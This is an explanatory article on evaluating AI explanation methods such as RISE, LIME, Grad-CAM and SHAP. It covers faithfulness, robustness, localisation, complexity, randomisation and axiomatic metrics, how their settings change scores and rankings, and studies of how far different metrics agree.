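# Evaluating AI explanations with several metrics and varied settings

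## What is an explanation score, and what must its user choose?

Explainable AI is a field of machine-learning research that studies why models give the outputs they do. It mainly produces explanation methods, which are procedures that show which parts of an input, or of the model, produced a particular output. An explanation score measures how good such an explanation is. Researchers report these scores to show that a new method beats older ones, and practitioners use them to choose a method for their own model. The score depends on both the explanation and the choices that whoever computes it has to make.

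### From a prediction to a score

An image classifier receives a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave a photograph of several sheep to a widely used classifier called ResNet50, and its predictions included "cow". To find out why, they computed a number for every pixel and drew the numbers as a heatmap over the photo. The high values for "cow" were on the one black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep.

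Such a map is an attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. In an image the features are pixels, and in a loan application they are columns such as income and age. For an input with D features, an attribution is a list of D numbers. Some methods produce only positive numbers, while others also allow negative ones (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*).

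A heatmap's convincing appearance is weak evidence that it is correct. A simple test that needs no human judge is to remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure the model's confidence. If the prediction depends on those pixels, confidence should fall quickly. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) flipped pixels in handwritten digits this way in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the idea to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They remarked that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet raised the question of how to judge a heatmap objectively.

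Petsiuk and colleagues turned the test into a metric, a procedure that gives an explanation a quality score, and called it deletion. They record the probability of the predicted class on the intact image, set the N highest-ranked pixels to zero, and record the probability again, repeating this with the next N pixels until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A steep early drop leaves a small area, so a lower score is better. On a photograph of a goldfish, their own method, RISE, got a smaller area than two established methods, Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal gradients and feature maps, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on randomly masked copies of the image.

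Nearly every step of the recipe involves a choice. One is the masking rule, which determines what replaces a removed feature. An evaluator could set the pixels to zero, use a constant grey, or blur the region. Any of these can introduce false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval region revealed on a plain canvas as a "balloon". For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For the companion metric, insertion, which adds pixels back and gives a better score when confidence rises quickly, they started from a blurred image, partly because this gave higher scores for all methods. These decisions are sensible, but another careful evaluator could have made different ones.

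The user must also decide when to stop deleting pixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) masks at most 15% of the pixels, on the grounds that a mostly erased image no longer resembles real data and the model's response to it becomes less representative. It also runs deletion in both orders, starting with either the most important pixels or the least important. The user of this metric must therefore choose a masking rule, a removal order, a step size and a stopping point. Each of these is a setting, and a metric with all its settings fixed is a configuration.

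### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its predictions with known labels. Testing an explanation the same way would require a list of each feature's true importance. Such lists are rare, partly because, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes, researchers have no agreed definition of importance.

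Asking people to mark the relevant region does not solve this. If a classifier labels a photo "car" because of the road, a correct explanation highlights the road, but it would score poorly against a hand-drawn box around the car. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of truth: which features determine the label in the world, and which features the model uses. Most evaluations of explanations are concerned with the second, even when the model relies on the wrong features.

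A true explanation can be defined in some special cases. For logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through a fixed curve, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) treats the model's own coefficients as the true explanation, but it offers no equivalent for neural networks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead build artificial images, tables and time series from which they can remove a component without masking artefacts. They define a component's importance as the drop in the model's output when it is removed. The results still depend on this definition. If a bird's beak and wings are each enough for the classification, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both receive an importance of zero.

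Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, drew a general conclusion from the missing answers, which they call the Challenge of Unverifiability. Their notation is useful well beyond that argument. In slightly simplified form, an explanation and its score are

e = Φ(x, f, y; λ)

q = Ψ(Φ, x, f, y; τ)

Here x is the input, f is the model and y is the predicted class. The explanation method Φ (phi), with settings λ (lambda), produces the explanation e. The metric Ψ (psi), with settings τ (tau), produces the score q.

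The argument starts with the data and the model, which people can check because labels exist for them, and then moves to e, which they cannot check because it has no label. The metric takes e as an input, so any uncertainty about e carries over to q. Nobody can therefore establish that the metric is valid, meaning that it measures the property it is supposed to measure, because that would require comparing its scores with correct ones.

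Reliability, or whether the metric gives similar results under similar conditions, can still be tested. An evaluator can keep the explanation method and the metric fixed, change the input or the model too slightly to affect the prediction, and check whether the score also stays about the same. Hedström and colleagues also require the score to change when the disturbance is severe. Without this requirement, a metric that returned 0.5 for everything would pass perfectly.

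The argument seems hard to refute for neural networks on natural data. It is weaker where the truth is known by construction, although Hedström and colleagues warn that even in toy datasets the supplied labels may not match what the trained model does. Reliability also proves little, since a deletion score could be perfectly consistent and still mostly measure how badly black patches disrupt the network. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) lists this as the metric's main limitation.

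### Settings of the method and settings of the metric

λ and τ are easy to confuse because both can involve the same sort of value. Sliding Patch, one of the oldest explanation methods for images, moves a grey square across the picture and records how far the class probability drops at each position. The size and colour of the square belong to λ because they affect the explanation itself. If an evaluator then scores the resulting heatmap with deletion and fills the removed pixels with grey, that grey belongs to τ because it affects only the explanation's score.

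Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) carried out an early systematic study of λ in *SAM*. They examined seven attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using two standard classifiers (GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) and two versions trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image. For the methods that have settings, they changed one setting at a time. They varied the patch size in Sliding Patch, the random seed and number of image segments in LIME, and the number of noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages over. In Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest blur that destroys the prediction, they varied the blur radius, number of steps and seed.

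The explanations varied considerably with their settings. On a similarity index where 1 means identical images, LIME heatmaps for ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed averaged 0.56. On GoogLeNet, heatmaps made with patch sizes between 5 and 53 pixels averaged 0.62. No patch size is safe for every image, because a suitable size depends on the size of the relevant object, which someone explaining a new photograph does not know in advance. Two test images each contained one tennis ball on a black background, 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other. For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. For the large ball, patches of 29 pixels or less produced a blank map, because covering so little of the ball hardly affected the prediction.

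The scores also varied with patch size. With ResNet-50 and the wide range of patch sizes, the insertion score of a single image had a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Even when the patch size changed by only one pixel and the heatmaps looked almost identical, a metric for the heatmap's error in locating the main object had a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

Published comparisons seldom showed any of this, because researchers usually average scores over the whole dataset before comparing them. Suppose one seed gives two images scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and another seed gives them 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.2 both times, though each image's score has changed by 0.2. Changing the seed tends to raise some images' scores and lower others', so averaging hides changes that still affect a person who receives an explanation of a single decision. Settings that shift most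 images' scores in the same direction do change the average. Bansal and colleagues found that the number of segments in LIME moved the dataset-wide insertion score about 130 times as much as the seed did.

More recent work finds the same problem outside images. SHAP, a popular method for tabular data, scores each feature by its average contribution across many combinations of features. In practice, it estimates this average from a random sample of background rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran it on one rejected loan application with the same trained model. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

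### Comparing rankings

Few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review that sorts the field's metrics into 41 groups. A deletion score of 0.12, for example, means little by itself. Evaluators therefore mostly use scores to rank methods, and the natural way to test whether a setting matters is to see how much the ranking changes with it.

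Petsiuk and colleagues compared four explanation methods on ImageNet images with ResNet50, and the deletion and insertion metrics ranked them in the same order. Average deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding window. Average insertion scores, where higher is better, were 0.727, 0.694, 0.677 and 0.662 for the same methods in that order.

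A rank correlation expresses such agreement as a number from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau (unrelated to the τ above) compares the rankings pair by pair. Four methods form six pairs, so tau is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, with the result divided by six. Spearman's rho uses the distance each method moves between the rankings. For four methods, it is 1 minus one-tenth of the sum of the squared changes in rank. The table compares the order RISE, LIME, Grad-CAM, sliding window with some invented alternatives.

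| Order under another configuration | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, LIME, Grad-CAM, sliding window | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RISE, Grad-CAM, LIME, sliding window | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| LIME, RISE, Grad-CAM, sliding window | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| LIME, Grad-CAM, sliding window, RISE | 3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Sliding window, Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Each reversed pair is a ranking reversal, meaning that a change of metric or setting changed which of the two methods scores better. Swapping LIME with Grad-CAM lowers the correlation exactly as much as swapping RISE with LIME, but only the second swap changes the winner. At a correlation of 0.67, the best method may therefore stay the same or change, depending on which pair is reversed. The size of the gap between scores also matters. The average deletion scores of LIME and Grad-CAM differ by 0.0015. In the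 SAM experiments, changing only the seed gave LIME's deletion score on a single ResNet-50 image a standard deviation of 0.028. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images, but the order of LIME and Grad-CAM on any one photograph looks close to arbitrary.

Researchers also use rank correlation to compare the features in two explanations, but it can miss changes in the size of the attributions. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to an unchanged income classifier. The order of the features hardly changed, with a median Spearman correlation above 0.979. But between 45% and 94% of the people, depending on the bands, had a large change in the SHAP value for age while their predicted class stayed the same. Patel counted a change as large if it exceeded nearly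 all the changes that came from rerunning SHAP with nothing altered, a baseline that many comparisons lack. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite case, in which the distance between two lists of attributions looked small while the top features changed places.

### Several metrics, several settings

If no one can establish which configuration is right, a result from a single configuration rests on an assumption the reader cannot see. An evaluator can instead score explanation methods with several metrics that measure different properties, run each metric under several defensible settings, and check which conclusions hold throughout. These settings form the feasible set, meaning the configurations an informed evaluator would accept as reasonable for the task. Varying the settings of one metric would not be enough, because the choice of metric can also change the ranking. Hedström and colleagues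 compared three explanation methods on a digit classifier using two metrics of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. The plain gradient ranked first under one metric and last under the other.

Comparing several configurations exposes conclusions that depend on one arbitrary value, which authors have not often looked for. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found that few metrics come with any sensitivity analysis when first proposed. But the comparison does not supply the missing ground truth. If every configuration masks pixels in a way that confuses the model, their agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

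The extra runs take computing time but little programming. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit with more than 30 metrics. Its sample code for a pixel-removal test sets the masking rule with a single argument, "black".

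## Which properties do metrics measure, and why is one not enough?

Each metric measures only one aspect of an explanation's quality. Hedström and colleagues sorted the metrics in the Quantus toolkit into six families and counted nine for faithfulness, six for localisation, four for robustness, three each for complexity and axiomatic tests, and two for randomisation. The three other toolkits they compared it with offered one or two metrics each.

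An invented model, small enough to work through by hand, shows how the formulas behave. It takes three features and returns f(x) = 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃. The input to explain is x = (1, 1, 1), so the output is 9. Removing a feature means setting it to 0, which lowers the output by 5, 3 or 1. Three explanations compete:

- The exact map gives each feature its true contribution, (5x₁, 3x₂, x₃), which is (5, 3, 1) here.
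- The single-feature map assigns the whole output to x₁, which gives (9, 0, 0).
- The flat map is (3, 3, 3) for every input.

### Faithfulness

Pixel flipping is the test behind the deletion score. As a formula, the area under its curve is:

AUC = Σₖ (yₖ + yₖ₊₁)(pₖ₊₁ − pₖ) / 2

Here yₖ is the output at point k on the curve, pₖ is the fraction of features removed by that point, and each term is the area of one strip under the curve. With the exact map, the outputs are 9, 4, 1 and 0, and the area is 3.17. The single-feature map leaves x₂ and x₃ tied, so either could be removed first, and the area averages 3.50 over the two orders. The flat map ties all three features, and its area averages 4.50. A lower area is better, so the exact map scores best.

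Pixel flipping uses only the order of the attributions. Faithfulness correlation also uses their sizes:

FC = corr( Σ_{i∈S} eᵢ , f(x) − f(x_S) )

S is a randomly chosen subset of features, eᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and x_S is the input with the features in S masked. The evaluator draws many subsets and correlates their total attributions with the drops in output caused by masking them. Squaring the exact map's values to (25, 9, 1) doesn't change its pixel-flipping score, but it lowers the faithfulness correlation from 1 to 0.98 when each subset contains one feature. The single-feature map still scores 0.87, although it assigns zero attribution to two features that matter. The flat map has no score because a correlation is undefined when one list is constant.

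The removal order also affects what pixel flipping tests. Removing the most important features first tests whether the model's output depends on the highlighted features, while removing the least important first tests whether the highlighted features are enough by themselves. *Unifying VXAI* lists 75 publications that propose tests in which the explanation determines what to remove, and ten that propose tests in which it does not, such as faithfulness correlation.

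### Robustness

Robustness metrics compare the explanation of an input with the explanations of its neighbours. Two common ones are max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate:

MS = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

LLE = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

In both, e(x) is the explanation at x, and the maximum is over every neighbour x′ within radius r. The bars denote the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Lower scores are better. At r = 0.1, max-sensitivity is 0.50 for the exact map, 0.59 for the single-feature map and 0 for the flat map. The Lipschitz estimates for the same three maps are 5, 5.9 and 0.

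Subhash and colleagues point out that an explanation can have a low max-sensitivity and still change abruptly somewhere inside the neighbourhood. But the Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs, so an abrupt change between two almost identical inputs produces a very high score. Both metrics are maximums over the neighbourhood, which can rarely be computed exactly for a neural network. Evaluators therefore sample neighbours, and the sampled maximum can only match or underestimate the true one. Hedström and colleagues used ten samples in their meta-evaluation experiments.

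Both scores also depend on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies both scores by ten, though the heatmap looks the same. Hedström and colleagues therefore rescaled each explanation so that its average squared attribution was 1. They also divided max-sensitivity by the length of the input, a step that the version in Subhash and colleagues' survey omits. In the small example, rescaling turns the single-feature map into (1.73, 0, 0) for every nearby input. Its max-sensitivity drops from 0.59 to 0, which is now better than the exact map's.

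### Localisation

Localisation metrics test whether the attributions fall inside a region that someone has marked, usually the object in a picture. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution inside that region:

RMA = Σᵢ eᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ eᵢ

The value sᵢ is 1 for a pixel inside the region and 0 for one outside. A higher score is better, but it means little without the size of the region, because a flat map, which colours the whole image evenly, scores the fraction of the image that the region covers. In Hedström and colleagues' experiments, the boxes covered 25% of the image in one dataset of digits on photographic backgrounds, and about 35% in two datasets of digits and clothing, where a score of 0.35 would be no better than a flat map's.

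Negative attributions can push the score outside its intended range. If the values inside the region add up to 10 and those outside to −8, the score is 10 / (10 − 8) = 5, though the maximum is supposed to be 1. An evaluator has to decide whether to drop the negative values, take absolute values or keep them unchanged.

### Complexity

Complexity metrics favour explanations that concentrate on a few features. Sparseness uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

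G = Σᵢ (2i − D − 1)aᵢ / (D Σᵢ aᵢ)

The aᵢ are the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest, and D is the number of features. The index is 0 when all attributions are equal and reaches (D − 1)/D when one feature has all of the attribution. The exact map scores 0.30, the single-feature map 0.67 and the flat map 0.

Entropy complexity first turns the attributions into shares, pᵢ = |eᵢ| / Σⱼ |eⱼ|, and then measures how evenly they spread:

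H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Lower scores are better here, and they are 0.94, 0 and 1.10 in the same order. The highest possible entropy is ln D, so it rises with the number of features. A flat map scores 6.7 on a 28 by 28 pixel image and 10.8 on a 224 by 224 one, so raw entropy is unsuitable for comparing explanations across image sizes.

Neither formula uses the model, and neither do 13 of the 41 groups of metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, which need only the explanation and sometimes the input. These metrics therefore cannot detect when an explanation is wrong about the model.

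### Randomisation

The model parameter randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. If the explanation hardly changes, it probably depends more on the picture than on what the model has learned. For instance, some methods may mostly trace edges in the picture.

MPRT = (1/V) Σᵥ corr(e, e⁽ᵛ⁾)

V is the number of layers, e is the original explanation, and e⁽ᵛ⁾ is the explanation after randomisation at layer v. Subhash and colleagues describe three versions of the test, which randomise all the weights at once, one layer at a time, or progressively more layers starting from the last.

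The correlation should be low. If randomisation changes the small model's weights from 5, 3 and 1 to 2, 6 and 4, the exact map becomes (2, 6, 4), which has a correlation of −0.5 with the original. The single-feature map becomes (12, 0, 0), which has a correlation of 1 with its original, so it fails.

### Axiomatic tests

Axiomatic tests check whether an explanation satisfies a formal rule. The best known is completeness, which requires the attributions to account for the whole difference between the output and a reference output:

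Σᵢ eᵢ = f(x) − f(x₀)

The reference input x₀ is often a black image or a row of zeros. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from x₀ to x. It satisfies the rule by design, so passing mainly confirms that the software computed the sum accurately.

In the small example, the attributions in all three maps add up to 9, so all three pass. A stricter rule, sensitivity-n, applies the same requirement to every subset of n features. The single-feature map fails it with n = 1, because it attributes 9 to x₁ but removing x₁ lowers the output by only 5. Subhash and colleagues note that this rule takes a lot of computation to check and that an explanation can satisfy it only where the model is locally linear.

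The axiomatic family is a loose grouping. Hedström and colleagues left it out of their meta-evaluation because its tests were ambiguous in practice. *Unifying VXAI* splits the family up by the property each test measures, on the grounds that "axiomatic" describes how a test works rather than what makes an explanation good.

### Settings the formulas leave open

None of these formulas determines a score by itself. The table lists what the user still has to choose.

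| Metric | Better score | Settings left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Lower | Masking rule, removal order, features per step, stopping point |
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | Masking rule, subset size, number of subsets, type of correlation |
| Max-sensitivity | Lower | Radius, type of noise, number of neighbours, distance measure, scaling of attributions |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Lower | The same as for max-sensitivity |
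| Relevance mass accuracy | Higher | Box or exact outline, treatment of negative attributions |
| Gini sparseness | Higher | Whether a feature is a pixel or a larger segment |
| Entropy complexity | Lower | Whether a feature is a pixel or a larger segment |
| Model parameter randomisation test | Lower | Order of layers, random draw, similarity measure, use of signs |
| Completeness | Smaller gap | Reference input, probability or raw score as output, tolerance |

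Evaluators have the fewest choices to make with complexity metrics and the most with faithfulness and robustness metrics, which both require them to alter the input.

### Properties outside the six families

The six families do not cover everything an evaluator might want to know. *Unifying VXAI*, whose last database search was in January 2025, draws on 362 publications and uses seven criteria. Four roughly match families in Quantus, whose names are in brackets: fidelity (faithfulness), continuity (robustness), parsimony (complexity) and plausibility (localisation). The paper counts randomisation tests towards fidelity, because an explanation that does not depend on the model's weights cannot reflect its reasoning.

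Quantus has no family of metrics for the other three criteria. Consistency means that the method gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input and model. Coverage is the share of cases for which the method returns an explanation, and efficiency includes its running time and the range of models it works on.

Research effort is uneven across the properties. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 18 measure fidelity directly and 12 measure plausibility, while consistency and coverage have two each and efficiency has one. This is partly because efficiency is easy to measure by timing a method, while fidelity has no accepted test. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with reference answers, which come from human annotation in 69 publications and from synthetic data in 50. Human annotations mostly test plausibility, so the most popular approach often does not test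 whether the explanation is true of the model.

### How a useless explanation can win

The next table scores the three maps from the small example on three metrics, without rescaling the attributions.

| Explanation | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Gini sparseness (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity, r = 0.1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact map | **3.17** | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Single-feature map | 3.50 | **0.67** | 0.59 |
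| Flat map | 4.50 | 0 | **0** |

Each map scores best on only one metric. An evaluator who reported only sparseness would recommend a map that omits two of the three features the model uses, while reporting only max-sensitivity would lead them to recommend one unrelated to the model.

Other properties are just as easy to satisfy. Any list of numbers with the right total satisfies completeness. A map that fills in the marked box gets a perfect localisation score, whatever the model does. A method that returns new random numbers on every run does well on the randomisation test, because two unrelated random maps have a correlation close to zero. The method seems to react to the new weights, but running it twice on the original model would show that its maps change just as much when the weights stay the same.

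It is harder for a nonsensical explanation to score well on faithfulness, but a perfectly faithful explanation can still be useless. A complete copy of the model, for example, reproduces its behaviour exactly but is no easier to understand. A method can also have an unfair advantage if it optimises the metric used to evaluate it. Subhash and colleagues give the example of LIME, whose explanations are optimal under local infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attributions and the actual change. If LIME outperforms other methods on this metric, that is therefore weak evidence that it would do well on others.

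Adding more metrics does not always help. A method that highlights the same small spot in the centre of every image is perfectly robust and very sparse. It also localises well whenever photographers have centred their subject, a weakness of comparisons with human annotations that *Unifying VXAI* mentions. The method could therefore score best in three of the six families. The randomisation test would reveal the problem, because the maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of exactly 1, and a faithfulness metric probably would too. An evaluation therefore needs at least one metric that depends on the model's behaviour, however many others it includes. *Unifying VXAI* also treats fidelity as the foundation, followed by consistency and continuity, and then by parsimony and plausibility.

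### When good properties conflict

Even a good explanation may be unable to score well on every metric. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants under 40 by their income and everyone else by their savings. Two applicants, aged 39 and 40, are otherwise identical, and both receive a score of 5. Compared with someone of the same age with no income or savings, a faithful explanation gives the younger applicant (5, 0) for income and savings, and the older one (0, 5). The explanation changes by 7.1 because of a one-year difference in age, so it would score very poorly on a robustness metric. A method that returned (2.5, 2.5) for both applicants would be perfectly robust but wrong about both.

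Many robustness metrics compare only inputs for which the model gives about the same output. That condition does not help here, because both applicants score 5. Subhash and colleagues describe a variant that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal activations. It could avoid penalizing an explanation that changes because the model has switched to different reasoning, but it requires access to those activations.

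An explanation can also be less stable than the model. Raw gradients, for instance, are often noisy even where the prediction barely changes. A poor robustness score may therefore come from the model or from the explanation method, and the score alone does not show which. Subhash and colleagues recommend making explanations as robust as possible while requiring a certain level of faithfulness. A strict limit on the Lipschitz estimate would suppress changes in the explanation even when a small change in the input alters the prediction.

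Stability and faithfulness need not conflict. Averaging the explanations of many nearby inputs makes explanations more stable, but the evidence on its effect on faithfulness is mixed. Subhash and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which averaging reduced faithfulness, and a proof by Yeh and colleagues that averaging increases it under certain assumptions. Averaging can remove noise that the explanation method introduced, but it can also blur a real boundary like the one at age 40.

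Faithfulness conflicts with simplicity because an accurate explanation of a model that uses 200 features may need 200 numbers. One compromise is effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the model's output within a chosen tolerance. This combines the two properties in one score, but it adds another setting, the tolerance.

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility belongs on the list. *Unifying VXAI* includes it because people have to interpret the explanation. Subhash and colleagues exclude it, arguing that an implausible explanation may accurately describe a faulty model. Their argument seems stronger when the goal is to find faults in a model, because rewarding plausible heatmaps would penalise methods that reveal those faults.

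### Two kinds of disagreement

When metrics of different properties rank explanations differently, the disagreement is useful. In the small example, it shows that the single-feature map is simpler because it leaves out real contributions. Which explanation is better depends on its purpose. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list in which every item would change the decision, with a scientist studying protein interactions, who can discard false leads from a longer list but would not want to miss a real one.

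Disagreement between metrics of the same property is a measurement problem, and it can arise even when settings don't cause it. For example, the explanation (14, 3, 3) is simpler than (10, 10, 0) by the Gini index (0.37 against 0.33, where higher is simpler), but more complex by entropy (0.82 against 0.69, where lower is simpler). Both calculations are correct, but here the Gini index gives more weight to having one dominant feature, and entropy gives more weight to leaving a feature out entirely. An evaluator who wants the simpler explanation has to decide which of these "simpler" means.

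Faithfulness metrics can also disagree, which is more serious. In the digit experiment, the plain gradient ranked first under one of two faithfulness metrics, pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation, and last under the other. The user's needs could not determine which ranking to use, because both metrics are supposed to measure the same property. The two metrics may define faithfulness differently, a masking rule or subset size may have distorted one of the scores, or one metric may simply be unreliable. Averaging the two ranks would hide the disagreement without showing which explanation is more faithful.

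## Do different metrics agree in practice?

Metrics that measure different properties mostly rank explanations differently. Among metrics that measure the same property, complexity metrics often agree, robustness metrics agree in some studies and contradict each other in others, and faithfulness metrics are the least consistent. Researchers check agreement by scoring the same explanations with many metrics and correlating the rankings.

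A high correlation between two metrics may mean that they are redundant or that they share a flaw. A low correlation may mean that they measure different properties, or that at least one of them produces mostly noise.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) was an early comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. It scored four explanation methods and an edge detector with pixel deletion, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. It also used a metric that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone. The paper concluded that the metrics did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) later compared 20 metrics and 17 methods on photographs, 3D medical scans and 3D shapes made of points.

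### Fourteen metrics on the same explanations

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, studied the metrics themselves. They used nine explanation methods to explain the predictions of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and of another ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of the methods use gradients, five combine the network's feature maps (Grad-CAM and four related methods), and the last is RISE.

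They added three control explanations, which are deliberately uninformative maps used to check a metric: random noise, a Sobel filter (which traces edges), and a Gaussian blob in the centre of the image. Of the 14 metrics, six were for faithfulness, three for robustness, three for complexity, and two for randomisation.

For each metric, Stassin and colleagues averaged every method's scores over the 2,000 images, then calculated Kendall's tau between each pair of metrics. Twelve kinds of map form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means that two metrics rank one pair of maps in opposite orders. They called two metrics potentially redundant if tau exceeded 0.9, or about three reversed pairs or fewer. They also corrected their significance tests for the large number of comparisons.

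No correlation between metrics of different families was significant for both ImageNet classifiers. The test used only 12 maps and a strict correction, so it could have missed moderate correlations, but the most natural explanation is still that the families measure different properties. Klein and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Expected Gradients averages a form of Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs. It was among their best methods for faithfulness and robustness, but on photographs it ranked last of 17 on all three complexity metrics.

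### Complexity metrics: redundant, flawed or both

Gini sparseness and entropy complexity ranked the maps almost identically in Stassin and colleagues' experiments. Tau was 0.97 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 1.0 for VGG-16 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. The two metrics look redundant, since both measure how unevenly the attributions are spread.

Klein and colleagues also found almost no disagreement between complexity metrics, but they suspected a shared flaw. The metrics ranked Grad-CAM and its relatives as more complex than LRP, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, even though the Grad-CAM maps look more localised and less noisy to a person. The formulas don't account for whether highlighted pixels are next to each other, so one compact region of 5,000 pixels counts as more complex than 500 pixels scattered across the image. The metrics seem to be both redundant and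 flawed here, and adding a third formula of the same kind would not help.

However, the two metrics are not redundant in every setting. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on four models that process documents such as forms and receipts. The tests used eight datasets and covered three tasks: classifying a document, labelling its words and answering questions about it. Sparseness, entropy and a count of non-negligible attributions had Spearman correlations with one another of only about 0.54 to 0.66.

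Noise probably explains part of this drop. Most differences in sparseness between the methods were not statistically significant, so chance can change their order. Saifullah and colleagues also added up the attributions within each word or image patch before scoring them, which removes much of the fine detail that distinguishes a speckled map from a smooth one. Stassin and colleagues included a broad Gaussian blob that complexity metrics consistently ranked poorly, and agreement on such an easy case raises the correlation.

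Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) report results that are harder to reconcile with redundancy among metrics. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, they applied ten metrics to five explanation methods and a random control on three datasets of satellite images. Sparseness ranked DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network, first on all three datasets. Entropy ranked a different method first on each: Occlusion (the sliding-patch method), LIME and Grad-CAM. On BigEarthNet, Occlusion was the best of the five methods by entropy and the worst by sparseness.

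The contradiction may come from how the two metrics treat negative attributions. As printed in the paper, the sparseness formula uses signed attributions, while the entropy formula uses absolute values. Neither formula uses the model or a masking rule, so those cannot have caused the contradiction directly. An evaluator cannot assume that the two metrics are interchangeable without checking them on the explanations being evaluated.

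Satellite images also show that a sparser explanation is not always better. For a scene covered almost entirely by forest, an Occlusion map that highlighted all the forest had a sparseness of 0.08, while an LRP map concentrated on a small area had 0.47. Klotz and colleagues considered the LRP map misleading because evidence for "forest" appeared throughout the image.

In *DocXEval*, effective complexity had little or no correlation with the other complexity metrics because of how it is defined. Saifullah and colleagues compute it by masking features until the model's output changes. Stassin and colleagues and Klein and colleagues use the same name for a count of attributions above a threshold, which does not involve the model. A correlation measured for one version is therefore weak evidence about the other.

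### Robustness metrics: two meanings of stability

Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity are nearly redundant by design, because they take the maximum and the mean of the same kind of measurement. Stassin and colleagues found a tau between the two of 0.91 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 1.0 for VGG-16 and 0.88 on CIFAR-10.

Some robustness metrics agree closely, but others seem to measure different things. In Klein and colleagues' ranks for photographs, the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity have a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But the Lipschitz estimate is almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with relative input stability, which compares the percentage change in the explanation with the percentage change in the input. Integrated Gradients ranked first on the Lipschitz estimate and 11th on relative input stability, while a map of the network's raw attention ranked 10th and second, respectively.

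Noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because two other relative stability metrics ranked every method within one place of its rank under relative input stability. A more plausible cause is how the metrics are defined. If an attribution is close to zero, a tiny absolute change is a large percentage change, so relative metrics may give worse scores to methods whose maps contain many near-zero values.

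Klotz and colleagues found contradictions even between the Lipschitz estimate and average sensitivity, both of which they rescaled so that higher is better. Each cell in the table gives the average sensitivity score first and the Lipschitz score second.

| Explanation | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.99 |
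| LIME | 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
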